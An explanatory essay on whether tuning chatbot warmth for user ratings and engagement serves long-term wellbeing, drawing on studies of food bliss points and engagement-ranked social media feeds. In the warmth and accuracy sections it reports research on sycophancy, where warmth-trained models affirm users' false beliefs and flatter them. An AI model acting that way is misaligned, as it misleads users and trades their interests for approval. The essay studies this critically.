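# Optimizing AI warmth for user preference and for user wellbeing

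## What chatbot warmth is and how preference, engagement and wellbeing are measured

A chatbot's warmth is how friendly, caring and personally interested its replies sound. Developers can raise or lower it, and they usually judge the result by whether people like the replies, rate them well or come back for more. Wellbeing, meaning how a person's life is going over weeks or longer, is harder to judge by because it takes longer to measure and many things besides a chatbot affect it. People may or may not be better off with the amount of warmth they prefer. This question is most pressing for companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a friend also reported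 more loneliness, though the survey cannot show whether the loneliness came before or after they used the chatbot.

Suppose a user writes that they have a job interview on Thursday and asks how to prepare. A plain reply might say, "Read about the company, prepare three examples from your past work, and practise them aloud." A warm reply might give the same advice but begin with "Congratulations on getting the interview!" and end with "Nerves are normal, and I'd love to hear how Thursday goes." These additions congratulate the user, reassure them and express interest in their life. The invitation to report back also gives them a reason to return.

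Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that OpenAI added settings for warmth and enthusiasm in December 2025. According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the "Less" setting for warmth should change the tone of an answer but not its length or completeness. The page's own sample answers to a request for interview tips are not quite equally complete. The warmer one opens with "You've got this" and recommends strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team, while the cooler one also covers researching the company and confirming the logistics. Two short samples are no evidence about ChatGPT in general, but they illustrate why warm and plain replies are hard to compare, since the content tends to change along with the tone.

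### Warmth, agreement and accuracy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. This definition, the most careful in this literature, draws on the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that one of the main things people judge about others is whether they mean to help or harm. By this definition, a reply can be warm whether or not it is true or takes the user's side.

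The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) measures a text's warmth with a score computed using GPT-2, an older language model. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability after words like "The friend said" and its probability after words like "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that replies from the models trained for warmth seemed warmer.

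Warmth is distinct from both agreement and accuracy. A reply can be warm while disagreeing, as in "I can see how much work went into this, and I think the second page will lose your reader", or cold while agreeing, as in "Correct." Both warm and cold replies can be right or wrong. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it can also be warm or cold. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) divides it into sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it answers 5 to a problem after the user claims the answer is 5, when it would otherwise have answered 6. It shows sycophantic praise if it tells the user "You are fantastic", whatever answer it gives.

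Experimenters can vary a chatbot's warmth and its agreement with users separately, and users' reactions depend on the combination. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, randomly assigned 224 people to a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either shifted its stance towards the user's or kept its own. People found the complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it shifted its stance, but they trusted the neutral one more when it did so. They seem to have been suspicious of agreement when it came with flattery, and to have taken it as a sign of good judgement when the tone was neutral.

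People's perceptions of warmth and sycophancy overlap, though. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people across three samples read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three related groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning assumptions), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation). Participants also tended to see chatbots that scored high on sycophancy as empathetic. Excitement was associated with favourable impressions and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed.

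The excitement items would fit the warm interview reply above, which contains no falsehood and little flattery. People who seem to like sycophantic chatbots may therefore be responding partly to enthusiasm. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for warmth alone raised their error rates and made them more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. So although the three properties are defined separately, a developer who increases one may also change the others.

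### How warmth gets into a model

A chatbot begins as a base model, a network trained to predict text, which has no consistent conversational style. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into an update of ChatGPT, and the broad steps are common across the industry.

Fine-tuning, which comes first, is further training on chosen examples. OpenAI uses ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If the examples are warm, the model becomes warm. Ibrahim and colleagues did this deliberately. They took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 pairs of messages, rewrote each chatbot reply to be warmer while trying to keep the same content, and trained five models on the result. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. Whoever writes or selects the examples decides how warm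 they are, so user approval affects this step only if the developer picks examples that users rated highly.

It enters much more directly through a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good a reply is by some standard. In the usual method, people see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the standard formula turns a difference in scores into a probability of being chosen:

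P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. If people choose a warm reply 60% of the time over a plain one with the same content, the reward model learns to score the warm reply about 0.4 higher, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.405) = 0.6.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This step collects no new preferences, but it can amplify those already collected. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts from the starting model. At the optimum of that trade-off, the odds of a warm reply over a plain one grow by a factor of e^(score gap / penalty weight). With a gap of 0.405 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the factor is about 58. A model that initially gave warm and plain replies equally often would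 end up giving the warm one 98% of the time, although four people in ten preferred the plain one. Real training stops short of the optimum and mixes in other scores, so this calculation indicates only the direction of the effect.

OpenAI lists several scores used to train its models, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. It notes that the relative weights of these scores shape the final model. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI soon reversed the update.

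Developers can also change warmth without training, by using a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The warmth then reflects the developer's own taste, unless users choose the style from a menu.

Before release, companies run A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of the product and the company compares what they do. OpenAI describes small tests that look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. User approval therefore affects which model is released, even if it wasn't used in training. If a company builds several candidates that happen to differ in warmth and releases whichever one users like best, and does this for every update, its chatbot will drift towards the level of warmth users prefer in short tests. The main worry in *Neural steering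 vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people then use those models for months.

### What each kind of measure leaves out

An engagement metric measures behaviour, such as conversation length, messages sent or days of use. Companies often care most about retention, the share of users who are still using a product a set number of days after they started. These metrics are cheap to collect and cover every user without anyone filling in a form, but they don't record the reason for the behaviour. An hour-long conversation may mean that the user was enjoying it, that the chatbot kept failing to solve the problem, or that the user was putting off going to bed.

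A preference signal is anything a user does that a developer reads as approval of a reply, such as giving a thumbs-up, adding a heart reaction or choosing between two answers. It gives some indication of what the user thinks, but only about one reply at one moment, and only for users who choose to respond. It also can't reflect consequences the user hasn't experienced yet. For example, a user rates advice about a quarrel with their sister before speaking to her.

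Researchers measure wellbeing mostly with questionnaires that long predate chatbots:

- On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, people report how often they feel, for example, left out or short of companionship.
- The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, covers general wellbeing with five statements about the past two weeks, such as having felt cheerful. Each answer scores 0 to 5, and multiplying the sum by four gives a scale from 0 to 100.
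- On the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and the Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD), people report how often symptoms of depression and of anxiety have bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3).
- The Lubben Social Network Scale covers social contact: how many relatives and friends a person hears from, can confide in and could call on for help.

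The scales can give conflicting results. A person who spends evenings with a chatbot might score as less lonely on the UCLA scale while their Lubben score falls, and there is no formula for deciding whether that person is better off. The questionnaires also leave out some goods, such as long-term autonomy, which Kirk and Summerfield describe in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* as something to balance against immediate wellbeing.

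Researchers can't tell from a score alone what caused it, so they need a comparison group, preferably randomly assigned, and enough people in each group. A simple two-group trial needs roughly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small but could matter across millions of users. A trial with 100 people per group that finds no effect on wellbeing could easily have missed one of that size.

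Wellbeing is slow and expensive to measure, so preference signals and engagement metrics, which are easy to measure, serve as proxies for it.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction gives one reason to distrust those proxies. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that they can occur separately.

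Much of it concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many researchers once thought was the source of pleasure. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions still liked sugar but did not want it. They never ate or drank on their own, but when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they made the facial movements that signal enjoyment. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they showed no more sign of enjoying it. Robinson and Berridge's theory is that repeated drug use makes this system lastingly more reactive in some people, so wanting grows while liking stays level or falls.

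People may also fail to notice their own wanting. In one experiment the review describes, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of the drug and another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

For chatbots, a rating given just after a conversation is closer to a measure of liking, and retention is closer to a measure of wanting. A product could keep its users while their ratings of it fall, and a company that tracked only retention would count this as success. Wellbeing is separate from both, because people can like and want something that harms them or does nothing for them.

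It is uncertain how well the theory applies to chatbots, since the studies of rats and cocaine users concern sugar and drugs. Kirk and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots in a trial that used steering vectors to set how strongly a model sought a relationship. They measured wanting largely through self-reports, such as participants' intention to seek AI companionship in future. Wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense can operate without conscious desire, so a questionnaire might miss it or measure something else. Researchers can still test for the behavioural pattern, in which people seek out a thing more as they enjoy it less, without settling what happens in the brain.

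### An invented example of the gap

Some made-up numbers show what a gap between preference and wellbeing would look like. Let w be warmth, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the developer can produce). Let R be the average rating that users give straight after a conversation, and W their average wellbeing some months later, both out of 100:

R = 60 + 40w − 40w²

W = 50 + 10w − 25w²

Both curves rise and then fall. Ratings peak at w = 0.5 and wellbeing at w = 0.2.

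| Warmth w | Rating R | Later wellbeing W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 66.4 | 51 |
| 0.4 | 69.6 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 48.75 |
| 1 | 60 | 35 |

A developer who tunes for ratings chooses w = 0.5 and gets a rating of 70 and wellbeing of 48.75, which is lower than if the chatbot had no warmth. A developer who tunes for wellbeing chooses w = 0.2 and gets a rating of 66.4 and wellbeing of 51. An A/B test of the two versions would show that the first is rated 3.6 points higher, but not that its users' wellbeing is 2.25 points lower. Lowering w from 0.5 to 0.4 as a compromise raises wellbeing by 1.25 points and reduces the rating by only 0.4, because the rating curve is nearly flat around its peak.

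All of this follows from the formula for W, which is invented. The wellbeing curve could be flat, in which case warmth is a matter of taste and the developer may as well give people what they like. It could also peak at 0.5, so that tuning for ratings also tunes for wellbeing. Finding out which of these is closest to the truth takes data, and the answer may differ between products and users.

A gap can arise from separate peaks or because liking changes with repetition. Suppose that after twenty conversations the novelty has worn off and the rating formula has become 60 + 24w − 40w², which moves the peak from 0.5 to 0.3. Even leaving wellbeing aside, a developer who tested on first conversations would have shipped a chatbot warmer than its regular users want.

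Finally, an average can hide a harmed minority. If 95% of users gain one point of wellbeing and 5% lose fifteen, the average rises by 0.2, and the product will look harmless or slightly good in a trial that reports only the average. Addiction research gives some reason to expect such uneven effects. Robinson and Berridge cite figures of 25–40% for addiction among people who try heroin and under 4% for problematic use among patients prescribed opioids for pain. They attribute the differences to genes, past stress and the setting in which people take the drug. Kirk and colleagues likewise describe unhealthy dependency as severe but rare. To find such a group among chatbot users, researchers have to look at the spread of outcomes as well as the mean, or decide in advance who might be at risk, such as people who were already lonely, and recruit enough of them.

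## The bliss point in food and what taste tests miss

Food companies face much the same choice as chatbot developers. People enjoy sweetness, like warmth, up to a point, and a company can decide how much to add by asking people to taste different versions and choose the one they like most. The amount they prefer is called the bliss point. Retro Report, a maker of short documentaries, says Howard Moskowitz gets the credit for discovering it. Moskowitz is a food scientist and market researcher who helped create Prego spaghetti sauce and Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper. Food is a useful comparison because researchers have gone beyond taste tests and studied how eating a product for weeks affects people's health.

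### How to find a bliss point

Moskowitz started with sugar water. Tasters tried about eight solutions of different strengths and gave each one two numbers, one for how sweet it tasted and one for how much they liked it. Liking often rises with sweetness at first, peaks at some middle level and then falls, so a graph of the scores looks like an upside-down U. The simplest curve of this shape is a parabola:

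liking = a + bx − cx²

Here x is the amount of sugar, and the researcher picks the a, b and c that bring the curve closest to the scores. The curve peaks at x = b / (2c), which is the estimated bliss point.

In *Acceptance of sugar reduction in yoghurt among Moroccan population*, 201 people tasted yoghurts with seven levels of added sugar and scored how much they liked each one. At each level, some tasters neither liked nor disliked the yoghurt.

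| Added sugar (grams per litre) | Liked it | Disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 70% |
| 28 | 44% | 41% |
| 34 | 53% | 26% |
| 40 | 74% | 13% |
| 46 | 81% | 11% |
| 51 | 74% | 16% |
| 57 (full recipe) | 73% | 19% |

The most popular yoghurt had 20% less sugar than the full recipe, and the one with 30% less was as popular as the full recipe. A manufacturer could therefore remove that much sugar without losing customers. Testing for preference doesn't always push a product towards more of the pleasant ingredient.

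The estimated position of the peak depends partly on the curve fitted to the data. A parabola fitted to the six sweetened yoghurts peaks at about 49 grams, not 46. If the fit also includes the unsweetened yoghurt, the parabola keeps rising across the whole range, because the climb from 16% to 81% outweighs the small fall afterwards. Researchers therefore need to test several sweetness levels close to the likely peak, or fit a more flexible curve.

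The method also works for several ingredients at once. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Moskowitz tested 45 combinations of garlic, salt, spices and oils for the pickle company Vlasic and used a mathematical model to relate the ingredients to how much tasters liked the pickles. Many tasters preferred spicier pickles than the ones Vlasic sold. The company could not have learned this from its sales because it didn't sell the spicier kind.

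### Sips, meals and months

A bliss point holds only for a particular food and a particular test. In a large consumer study, *Relationships between Intensity and Liking for Chemosensory Stimuli in Food Models* found that liking rose and then fell as samples tasted saltier, but kept rising as they tasted sweeter. It cites earlier work in which liking for sweetened milk peaked at 10% sugar, roughly twice the concentration in the most popular Moroccan yoghurt.

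The test procedure may also affect the result. *Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics* compared ratings with another way of finding people's preferred sugar level, and also compared laboratory tests with home tests. In its rating test, people held each sample in their mouths for several seconds, scored it, spat it out and rinsed, twenty times in a session. Spitting lets people judge many samples without filling up, but it also means they don't eat enough for a very sweet food to become too much. Such a test may therefore favour a sweeter product than people would choose if they ate as much of it as they wanted.

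How much people like a taste also doesn't reliably predict what they eat. Čad, van der Kruijssen and colleagues compared three measures of how much adults liked sweetness with how much sugar and sweet food they ate, and found weak and inconsistent links (*Three independent measures of sweet taste liking have weak and inconsistent associations*).

Sensory-specific satiety explains part of the difference between a sip and a meal. As a person eats a food, their liking for it falls more than their liking for foods they haven't just eaten, which is why someone who has had enough pasta may still want dessert. In *How sensory properties of foods affect human feeding behavior*, people ate 15% more when cream cheese sandwiches came in three flavours, one after another, than when they got only their favourite flavour, which is the one a taste test would have picked.

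Product boredom builds up more slowly, over weeks. In *Are meat substitutes liked better over time?*, 89 non-vegetarians each ate one of three products at home 20 times in ten weeks: chicken, tofu or Quorn, a substitute designed to resemble meat. At first they rated chicken 81 out of 100, tofu 68 and Quorn 60. Boredom set in with all three, and after 20 meals the ratings no longer differed significantly. With roughly 30 people per product, a modest remaining gap could have gone undetected, but probably not one as large as chicken's initial 21-point lead over Quorn.

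Variety can slow this decline. In another home experiment, 105 people ate a meat sauce at dinner once a week for ten weeks. Those who got the same flavour every time became the most bored, and their ratings fell the most. Repetition can also make people like a food more, though mostly when it is unfamiliar and they were neutral or negative about it at first. Foods that people like from the start, such as chocolate, soup and juice, can lose some of their appeal. A first taste may therefore overestimate how much people will keep liking a product that is easy to like, and underestimate how much they would come to like one that takes time.

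### Trials of ultra-processed diets

A food that people tire of isn't necessarily bad for them. The best evidence on health comes from trials of ultra-processed foods such as sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, which are made industrially from food extracts and additives.

In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a research hospital for four weeks. Each ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed diet for the other two, in random order. The researchers offered about twice as much food as participants needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The two diets offered similar amounts of calories, carbohydrate, fat and fibre. Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed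 diet. Novelty may have contributed, since intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, but the difference between the diets was still 459 calories a day in the second week.

Participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. The two diets' ratings differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true difference is plausibly small, between zero and about 11 points. A company that only asked people how pleasant the diets were would have found little difference and missed the effect on how much people ate, which was 500 calories a day.

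In the later UPDATE trial, the diet that did better on some measures of preference led to less weight loss. The trial, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025), recruited 55 staff of a London hospital trust who were overweight or obese. Participants ate each diet at home for eight weeks, and both diets followed the UK's official advice on healthy eating. They lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.14 to 1.87 percentage points, so the minimally processed diet's advantage could be trivial or substantial.

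Participants rated the flavours and tastes of the minimally processed diet about one point lower than those of the ultra-processed diet. Ten people withdrew from the trial while eating the minimally processed diet, and nobody did while eating the ultra-processed one. Anyone who judged the two diets by flavour or retention would have picked the one that led to less weight loss.

The trial doesn't show a simple trade-off between pleasure and health, however. Overall ratings of the two diets did not differ significantly. Participants also rated the minimally processed diet lower for delivery and preparation, so inconvenience may account for some of the withdrawals. The health results were mixed. Triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, improved more on the minimally processed diet, while LDL cholesterol improved more on the ultra-processed one. Positive mood, the trial's closest measure of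 wellbeing, did not differ significantly between the diets.

Both trials rotated their menus every seven days, so the results can't show what happens when people eat the same product day after day. Dicken and colleagues rotated theirs to prevent boredom and sensory-specific satiety. Trials in this field are also small and short. The review *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that they have roughly 10 to 55 participants and last at most eight weeks.

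### Does tastiness cause overeating?

Moskowitz's claim about the bliss point concerns how much people like a product, which doesn't establish how much they will eat. In a passage that Michael Moss quotes, reproduced in the online dictionary Word Spy's entry for *bliss point*, Moskowitz writes that consumers like a product most at a middle level of sweetness, and that more is not necessarily better. In the stronger, popular account, food companies worked out the most delicious possible recipes and people couldn't stop eating the results. That account comes largely from journalism, especially Moss's 2013 article "The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food" in *The New York Times Magazine*. Hall and colleagues cite Moss, among others, for the suggestion that companies engineer ultra-processed foods to be unnaturally appetizing, but their own pleasantness ratings give that explanation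 little support.

Eating speed is a better-supported explanation. Participants in Hall's trial ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute, perhaps because the food was softer and easier to chew. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested this with two almost entirely ultra-processed diets that differed in texture. Forty-one adults ate each diet for two weeks, believing the study was about types of protein. They liked the diets equally, at around 70 out of 100, but ate 369 fewer calories a day on the one that took longer to eat. The effect showed no sign of fading. The slower diet also contained less fat, but a gap of about 310 calories remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

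This trial shows that texture can change how much people eat even when they like the food equally. It can't show that liking has no effect, because the researchers kept liking the same across the two diets. Within each diet, liking did help predict how much people ate. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* also states that people eat more as food becomes more palatable.

Energy density, the number of calories per gram, also seems to matter. Hall's two diets had similar energy density overall, but only because the ultra-processed meals came with drinks that contained added fibre. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed food had nearly twice as many calories per gram. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 1,680 meals from the trial and found that participants ate 57% more food by weight on the unprocessed diet but took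 in fewer calories. About half of that weight was food with less than one calorie per gram, mainly fruit and vegetables.

Reward may also play a role. In the reanalysis, people tended to eat more calories at meals in which carbohydrate and fat supplied similar amounts of energy. In earlier experiments, this mixture was more rewarding than the same calories from mostly one or the other. A croissant has this mixture, while cheese and pretzels do not. Ultra-processed lunches and dinners came closer to an even mixture than unprocessed ones. Some foods may therefore increase people's drive to eat without scoring higher for pleasantness, much as wanting can grow without liking. Brunstrom and colleagues looked for these patterns after the trial, so a new trial would have to test the explanation.

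Researchers disagree about what "hyperpalatable" means, which makes all this harder to settle. Some measure palatability by asking people how pleasant a food is, and others calculate it from ingredients such as fat and sugar. By the second method, a food can count as hyperpalatable even if nobody finds it especially tasty. Ludwig (2026), in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, argues that the concept is circular. Its proponents define hyperpalatable foods as those with combinations of nutrients linked to overeating, and then explain the overeating by saying the foods are hyperpalatable. Ludwig also asks why home cooking with the same nutrients wouldn't have the same effect.

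Ludwig's preferred explanation is that processing makes carbohydrates digest too quickly. In one experiment, people ate two meals with the same calories and sweetness, one of which digested faster. Four hours after the faster-digesting meal, they were hungrier and had more activity in a brain region involved in craving. This can't fully explain Forde's result, because the slower diet had a higher share of carbohydrate, although that trial did not isolate digestion speed. Ludwig acknowledges that no model of obesity built around carbohydrates or insulin has been generally accepted.

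In December 2025, San Francisco's city attorney sued several large food companies, alleging that they knowingly marketed addictive, "hyper-palatable" products. Ludwig warns that a settlement could backfire if it makes companies reformulate their food without addressing what causes the harm. If eating speed is the main cause, for example, a blander version of the same soft food might do little good.

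### What carries over to chatbots

Trials of food provide no evidence about conversation, although some people describe companion chatbots as junk food. Scientists understand fairly well how calories affect weight, but they have no comparable account of how a given amount of warmth affects loneliness or mood. Unlike food, a chatbot also responds to what its user says. Fullness eventually ends a meal, but it is unclear whether anything similar ends a conversation with a chatbot that always sounds pleased to continue.

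Developers can use the same method on chatbots by making versions that differ only in warmth, asking people to rate them and looking for a peak. Kirk and colleagues found an upside-down U of this kind when they varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. The food studies suggest that participants should also use one version for weeks and rate it repeatedly, since early rankings can disappear. They should be free to talk for as long as they like, because people may spend very different amounts of time with two equally pleasant versions. The developer also has to measure wellbeing separately.

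Food research also suggests the hypothesis that the chatbot version people rate highest in a first conversation may not be the one that is best for them over months. The trials of eating speed complicate this, because the feature people enjoy may not be the one that harms them. If some users spend more time with a chatbot than is good for them, the reason could be warmth, or it could be something more like texture in food, such as instant replies or ending every message with a question. To find out, a developer would have to vary those features while keeping warmth the same.

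## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Food companies ask people what they like, while social media companies mostly infer it from what people do. Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) have far more posts than anyone could read, so software decides which ones appear in each user's feed and in what order. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Feeds are a useful comparison for chatbots because companies have tuned them on user behaviour for years, and researchers have run large experiments on the results.

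### How a feed is ranked

Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes how Facebook ranks videos. A lightweight model picks about 1,000 candidates for the user, other models predict how relevant and valuable the user will find them, and the system scores the top 200 and sorts them by score.

The score is typically a weighted sum of predictions, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. A simple version would be:

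score = a × P(like) + b × P(reply) + c × expected viewing time

Each P is the estimated probability that this user will take that action on this item, and the company chooses the weights a, b and c. Real systems often have hundreds more terms, including penalties for low-quality content.

In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 10 whether it is friendly or furious, and each second of viewing has a weight of 0.01. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of getting a like from the user, a 1% chance of a reply and an expected viewing time of 5 seconds, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35. An infuriating political post has a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and an expected viewing time of 12 seconds, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.57 and appears first.

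Ranking by engagement keeps people on the platform. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Companies want to know which ranking weights maximize long-term retention, but finding out takes many large, long experiments. They usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing.

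### Two selves, one user

People can spend longer on a platform without getting more out of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how this happens. They compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The host means well in either case. The platform in their model also aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only what they do.

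The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
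- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self wants the first part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings a net benefit of v − W per item. The second part is the overrun, in which the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. It lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the parts together gives:

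average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform gradually make its content more hooking by raising p.

| Chance of being hooked, p | Items per session | Net benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer as the user benefits less from them. In the last row, a visit would have a net benefit of −4, so the reflective self decides not to open the app. The company would see engagement climb until the user abruptly quit.

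The company could also have lengthened sessions by making content that stays interesting for longer. With p = 0 and q = 0.875, the average session is 8 items and the net benefit is 8. The third row of the table also has 8 items per session, but a net benefit of only 2. The company therefore can't tell from session length alone which of these outcomes it has achieved.

Content that hooks users isn't always bad for them in this model, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 2p, the net benefit grows until p is about 0.68, when sessions average 7 items. Beyond that point the benefit shrinks, but sessions keep lengthening until they average about 19 items and the benefit reaches zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until sessions average 7 items.

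The model assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly judges whether a visit will be worth it. If so, retention is a better guide to benefit than session length, since people come back only when they expect to gain. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, provides evidence against this assumption. People who were paid to cut their social media use for a while kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the use was partly habit. They were also partly unaware of their own self-control problems. The paper estimates that such problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the paper's model of behaviour, but if it is even roughly right, a reflective self would have skipped many visits.

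### Which posts Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

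Overall, people preferred the ranked feed's tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The ranked feed's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, its tweets were more hostile to the other political side and left readers feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious, though also slightly happier.

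Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So engagement was generally a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for politics. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people on Facebook engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

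Milli's team also simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's feed, and more happiness. It also had fewer hostile tweets, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Giving people what they say they want can therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. Sycophantic chatbots raise a similar worry, since people may sincerely say they want a chatbot that agrees with them.

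The study was limited by its pool of twenty tweets, which is tiny compared with what Twitter can draw on, and by its participants, who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets and did not test whether participants' lives got better or worse over the following months.

### Effects on wellbeing

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and three colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They found that leaving improved people's wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations.

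*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments run before the 2020 election. In the Facebook experiment, one group deactivated their accounts for six weeks and a comparison group for only the first week. The six-week group scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement in the Instagram experiment was 0.041 standard deviations.

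*Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post about these results, raises a fair question about the size of the effect. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile, a change few people would notice in themselves. Participants also knew whether they had left Facebook, and some may have felt better because they expected to. Leaving social media may also help more than usual in the weeks before a presidential election, when the study took place.

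Deactivating an account removes everything at once, including messages from friends, so it can't show what the ranking does. To test that, researchers have to change the feed and leave the rest alone. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent trial of this kind, which used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants got either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

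The new feeds had no detectable effect on wellbeing, measured with the WHO-5 questions. The pooled estimate was −0.003 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.03), which rules out an average improvement as large as the one from leaving Facebook. But the extension worked only on computers, where participants spent less than ten minutes a day on the three platforms combined, and the alternative feeds mostly aimed to reduce political hostility. A feed designed to improve mood and used on phones might have a larger effect.

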